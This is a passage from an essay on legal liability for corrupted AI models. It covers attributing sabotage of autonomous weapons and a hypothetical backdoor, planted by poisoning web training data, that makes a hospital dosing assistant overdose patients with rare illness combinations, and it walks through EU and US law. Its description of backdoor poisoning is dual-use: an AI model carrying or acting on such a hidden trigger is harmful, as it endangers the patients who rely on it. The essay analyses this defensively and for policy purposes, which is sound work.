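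A holds most of the evidence for the corruption, including the training data, the weights and the access logs, but it also has a strong interest in blaming someone else. Deeks thinks A would have to contact C immediately and perhaps give it forensic information about the vehicles, partly to stop C from striking back. If C believes A did not mean to attack, it has no need to use force in self-defence.

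A bare statement from A should not persuade C of much. Suppose that C starts with a 10 per cent belief that sabotage was responsible, and thinks that A would allege sabotage in 90 per cent of real cases and in 60 per cent of cases where its own engineers had made a mistake. After hearing the allegation, C should believe it with probability

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.60) ≈ 14 per cent

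These numbers are invented, but A's allegation of sabotage will always be weak evidence if A would probably make it even when no sabotage had occurred. Independent access to the data and weights would provide much stronger evidence, though A may be reluctant to show a neighbour how its weapons recognise targets.

Even with full access, investigators may find poisoned documents but not who wrote them, or find a fault that could equally be an accident. B could also make the poison seem to come from another country. Deeks notes that international law has no agreed standard for how much proof a state needs, so C cannot know in advance whether its evidence will be enough. If C mistakenly takes countermeasures against an innocent state, C itself has broken the law.

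The Oslo Manual accepts that when two states struggle for control of a weapon and it crashes among civilians, responsibility may be impossible to attribute to either state. CCDCOE is more willing to assign responsibility, and would look at what each state could predict when it acted. This approach may help when both states are known, but it cannot help C if the saboteur is still unknown.

A will probably be the only state that C can pursue, unless an insider talks or B's files leak. This gives A a practical reason to keep a verifiable record of how it trained the vehicles, and to give an independent party a copy before anything goes wrong. C would have much less reason to trust a record that A produced only after the ship was hit.

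## What developers, suppliers and users owe when a model is corrupted

When a corrupted model injures someone in peacetime, the victim will usually sue a company or a hospital, because the saboteur is unknown, abroad or unable to pay. The company will argue that a criminal caused the harm. That argument carries almost no weight under European product liability law. Under American negligence law, its success depends on whether the company should have guarded against that kind of crime.

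Suppose a saboteur plants a backdoor in an open-weight language model by poisoning web pages that its developer trains it on. A software supplier downloads the model, fine-tunes it and sells it to hospitals as an assistant that recommends drug doses. The assistant recommends too much of a blood thinner when a patient has an uncommon combination of illnesses, which the supplier's tests never included. At one hospital, twelve patients bleed badly before a pharmacist notices the pattern. The developer, the supplier and the hospital meant well, but each skipped a check it could have run.

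### Liability without fault in Europe

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products, including software such as AI systems, even if the manufacturers were not at fault. According to the European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*, the new rules cover products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. A 1985 directive still governs older products, and lawyers have never been sure whether it covers software. If the supplier substantially modifies an older AI assistant after that date, even through an update, it counts as a new product.

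Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take safety-related cybersecurity requirements into account, and a security weakness can be a defect by itself. The patients do not have to explain how the assistant came to give dangerous advice, find a saboteur or prove that there was one. If the supplier withholds relevant evidence that it must disclose, the court presumes a defect. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the patients only have to show that a defect probably existed and probably caused their injuries.

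The supplier cannot reduce what it owes by blaming the saboteur. Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability stays the same when a defect and a third party's act together cause the harm, as when an outsider exploits a security weakness.

| Party | Is it liable to the patients under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Supplier that sells the assistant | Yes, including for faults in the model it downloaded |
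| Developer that supplies the model commercially | Yes, as the maker of a defective component |
| Developer that gives away open-source software outside any commercial activity | No |
| Hospital that buys the assistant | Normally no, but national law on medical negligence still applies |
| Hospital that builds its own assistant from the model | Probably, because a manufacturer includes anyone who makes a product for their own use |

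An open-weight model does not automatically qualify for the open-source exemption. The directive describes open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared and which anyone may freely use, change and pass on. A model with a restrictive licence may not fit that description, and a company that gives away weights to attract paying customers may be acting commercially, which would also rule out the exemption. Whoever published the poisoned collection of web pages is probably not liable, since the directive does not treat information as a product.

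The supplier's best defence is to prove that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough to reveal the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a supplier cannot excuse itself by saying it had never heard of backdoor scanners. But existing scanners miss some backdoors, and a court would have to decide whether one of those "could be discovered". If that depends on whether a published method would have found the particular backdoor, the supplier could rerun the checks and use their failure as evidence. Member states may also remove this defence for certain products, so patients with identical claims could win in one country and lose in another.

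The time limit suits ordinary defects better than dormant ones. Under the directive, a claim expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury is slow to appear. If a backdoor first misfired in the eleventh year and injured a patient immediately, the extension would not apply, and the patient would be too late to claim unless a substantial modification had restarted the period.

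### The AI Act's poisoning clause

The EU's AI Act tries to prevent the kinds of injuries that product liability law compensates. Its *Article 15*, published online by the European Commission, requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change how the systems behave. This must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data or of pre-trained components, such as the model the supplier downloaded.

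The duty is to take suitable measures, which is reasonable when no known method can guarantee that a large model has not been corrupted. A successful attack therefore does not prove that the supplier breached this duty. The article deals separately with ordinary errors and faults, whereas *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that unintended changes in a model's outputs can have hostile or innocent causes. A supplier has to prepare for both, which helps a hospital that cannot tell sabotage from a mistake.

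The clause does not yet bind the supplier. Most medical AI counts as high-risk because an outside body must assess it before sale, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains in *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. But lawmakers postponed the duties for high-risk systems in July 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment or policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. A supplier that lawfully sells an assistant before the relevant date can keep selling the same type afterwards without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) justifies the delay on the grounds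 that technical standards and national assessment bodies were not ready.

The clause may never apply to medical devices in this form. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* describes a December 2025 proposal that would exempt them from the AI Act's high-risk requirements but let the Commission add specific rules later. According to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026), the European Parliament is due to vote on the revision of the medical device rules in December 2026.

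The timetable affects compensation as well as prevention. Under the liability directive, a court presumes a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the injury in question. Patients injured in 2027 could not rely on the poisoning clause for that presumption, though they might be able to rely on the existing medical device rules.

### Negligence and other people's crimes in the United States

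American law also imposes strict liability for defective products, but courts disagree about whether software is a product. The patients might therefore have to prove negligence, meaning that a defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure injured them.

Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an influential summary of American case law, a careless person who merely gave someone else the opportunity to commit a deliberate crime is normally not liable for the harm. But if the risk of that crime is one of the reasons the person had to be careful, the crime does not excuse them. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a landlord in Washington had let security lapse while crime in the building increased. An intruder attacked a tenant in a hallway, and the appeals court held the landlord liable.

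A closer comparison is *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988), a case brought after a woman died from taking a Tylenol capsule that someone had filled with cyanide. The poisoning was foreseeable, because seven people had died in the same way in 1982, but the manufacturer had since introduced tamper-resistant packaging. A federal court ruled for the manufacturer, reasoning that manufacturers do not have to make tampering impossible. By the same reasoning, a developer that had carefully screened its data and signed its files could have a good defence even if an attacker still managed to corrupt the model.

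How much care is reasonable depends partly on cost. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand proposed that a party is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that an audit costs 100,000 dollars and would catch half of all backdoors, that one downloaded model in 1,000 has one, and that a backdoor would do 10 million dollars' worth of harm at each hospital. The expected saving is

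one hospital: 0.001 × 0.5 × 10,000,000 = 5,000 dollars

supplier with 200 hospitals: 200 × 5,000 = 1,000,000 dollars

With these invented figures, it is reasonable for the hospital to skip the audit, but not for the supplier. The developer has an even stronger reason to audit the model, because one audit could protect the customers of every supplier that uses it.

Causation is harder for the patients to prove. They generally have to show that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the injury. If the best available audit finds only 40 per cent of such backdoors, a supplier that ran no audit can argue that an audit would probably have missed this one. Some states compensate patients for a lost chance of a better outcome, but mostly in claims against doctors and hospitals. American law could therefore protect a clearly careless supplier because detection is unreliable.

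### What counts as reasonable care over training data

The most detailed official advice is *AI Data Security* (2025), written by the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI with counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. The agencies advise organisations to use trusted sources and record where every item came from. Whoever changes a dataset should sign the change, and people should be able to add to the record but not rewrite it. Before each training run, the developer should verify the database's certificate and abandon the run if the check fails.

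The agencies recommend that anyone using someone else's model get assurances about the data behind it and strongly consider asking for a formal certificate that the data contains nothing known to be compromised. They advise caution without such assurances. In the hospital case, the supplier should at least have asked the developer for them. But the developer could have signed the certificate honestly, because it did not know about the poisoned pages.

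The agencies are strictest about text that crawlers collect from the web. They say an organisation without the resources to check this text should not use it until there is some reliable way to establish trust in it. Few developers of large language models could do without web text, and the agencies accept that filtering it is "a best-effort endeavor" for which they cannot yet prescribe exact methods. They still want developers to provide evidence, such as test results, that their filters work.

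The agencies suggest adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, but this may not work, judging by the gibberish experiment published a few months later. They also say that abrupt changes in performance are more likely to indicate an attack, while gradual ones are more likely to come from a natural change in the data. The hospital's assistant would show neither sign, because its average performance barely changes.

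The advice is also voluntary. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) says only that government agencies, defence companies and operators of critical infrastructure are "encouraged" to review it. An American jury could still treat it as evidence of what a careful company does. A company that follows common practice can also still be held liable. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though few tug owners supplied them at the time. A whole industry can be careless about data in the same way. After the advice came out in May 2025, a large supplier would struggle to argue that poisoning was unforeseeable.

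### Sharing the blame

Suppose that the developer, supplier and hospital each skipped a check that had a 40 per cent chance of finding the backdoor. Each can truthfully say that its own check would probably have failed. But if the checks work independently, the chance that at least one would have succeeded is

1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78 per cent

The three parties together probably could have prevented the injuries, but a test that considers each one alone might excuse them all. That seems morally wrong, because each party knew, or should have known, that the protection depended on several people doing imperfect work, and one party's omission doesn't make another's harmless.

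Each party is to blame only if it did less than it reasonably should have, given what the precautions cost, what it knew and whom it could fairly trust. No party has to take every possible precaution. A hospital that spent its whole budget on auditing software, for example, would harm more patients than it saved. On the facts given, the supplier deserves most of the blame of the three, because it chose the model, put it to a dangerous use and could have tested more combinations of illnesses. The hospital deserves less if it relied on the supplier's assurances and had doctors review the doses. If nurses had reported strange recommendations for weeks and managers kept the assistant running, the hospital might deserve the most.

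The saboteur's guilt does not reduce any of this. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré observe that people ordinarily treat a free and deliberate act as breaking the causal chain between an earlier act and the harm. This explains why nobody would say that the supplier poisoned the patients. But Hart and Honoré also recognise a separate wrong in giving someone the opportunity to do harm. A guard who sleeps through a burglary has failed at the job, however wicked the burglar is. Likewise, the supplier is still guilty of carelessness, even though the saboteur is guilty of something much worse.

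Compensation is different, because it is a fixed sum that somebody has to pay. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), a California case about an assault outside a bar, the jury assigned 75 per cent of the fault to the attacker, 20 per cent to the bar and 5 per cent to the victim. The court let the bar pay only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. If the hospital's patients had 10 million dollars in such damages and a jury assigned 75 per cent of the fault to a saboteur whom nobody could find, the patients would recover at most 2.5 million. Other states do not reduce a careless defendant's payment this way if its duty was to prevent the crime. Under the EU directive, each liable company can be required to pay the victim the full amount, and can then try to recover part of it from the others.

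### Should developers pay?

The argument for making developers liable is strongest when they sell their models. Unlike patients, a developer chooses the training data, can examine it before anyone else and can spread the cost of injuries across its customers. Liability would also give it a financial reason to improve detection. No-fault liability would compensate patients even if everyone took reasonable care.

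However, a developer may have to pay for a backdoor that no amount of care would have revealed. Liability then works as compulsory insurance and does little to make the model safer. The problem is worse for developers of open-weight models, who cannot recall their models, do not know where people use them and may earn nothing from them, yet could face claims from thousands of hospitals. Some developers would probably stop publishing their weights. Owners would then lose the checks that require weights, and more hospitals might depend on the same few private models, so a single backdoor could reach more patients.

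Exempting non-commercial developers reduces this danger but moves the cost to suppliers, who may never have seen the training data. The directive allows this, which is defensible because the supplier chooses the model. A supplier that has to pay for hidden faults has a reason to prefer a model with published training data, such as Apertus. This works less well for a supplier with ten employees and no insurance.

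A sensible division would make commercial suppliers and developers liable even without fault, and require only ordinary care from those who give models away. Ordinary care could include publishing a digest of the weights, keeping a record of the training data and warning users after a credible report of poisoning. These steps cost little compared with training a model. The developer could also use the digest to show that a saboteur had altered a copy after release. The EU directive does not impose such duties on non-commercial developers, but it allows national negligence law to do so.

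None of this helps patients if the supplier is bankrupt and the developer is exempt. The directive allows countries to set up compensation schemes for such cases, "preferably not funded by public revenue". That preference makes sense for ordinary defects, because the industry that creates the risk should bear the cost. It makes less sense when the saboteur is a foreign intelligence service, because governments are responsible for protecting their countries from hostile states, and a small software company is unlikely to manage that alone.
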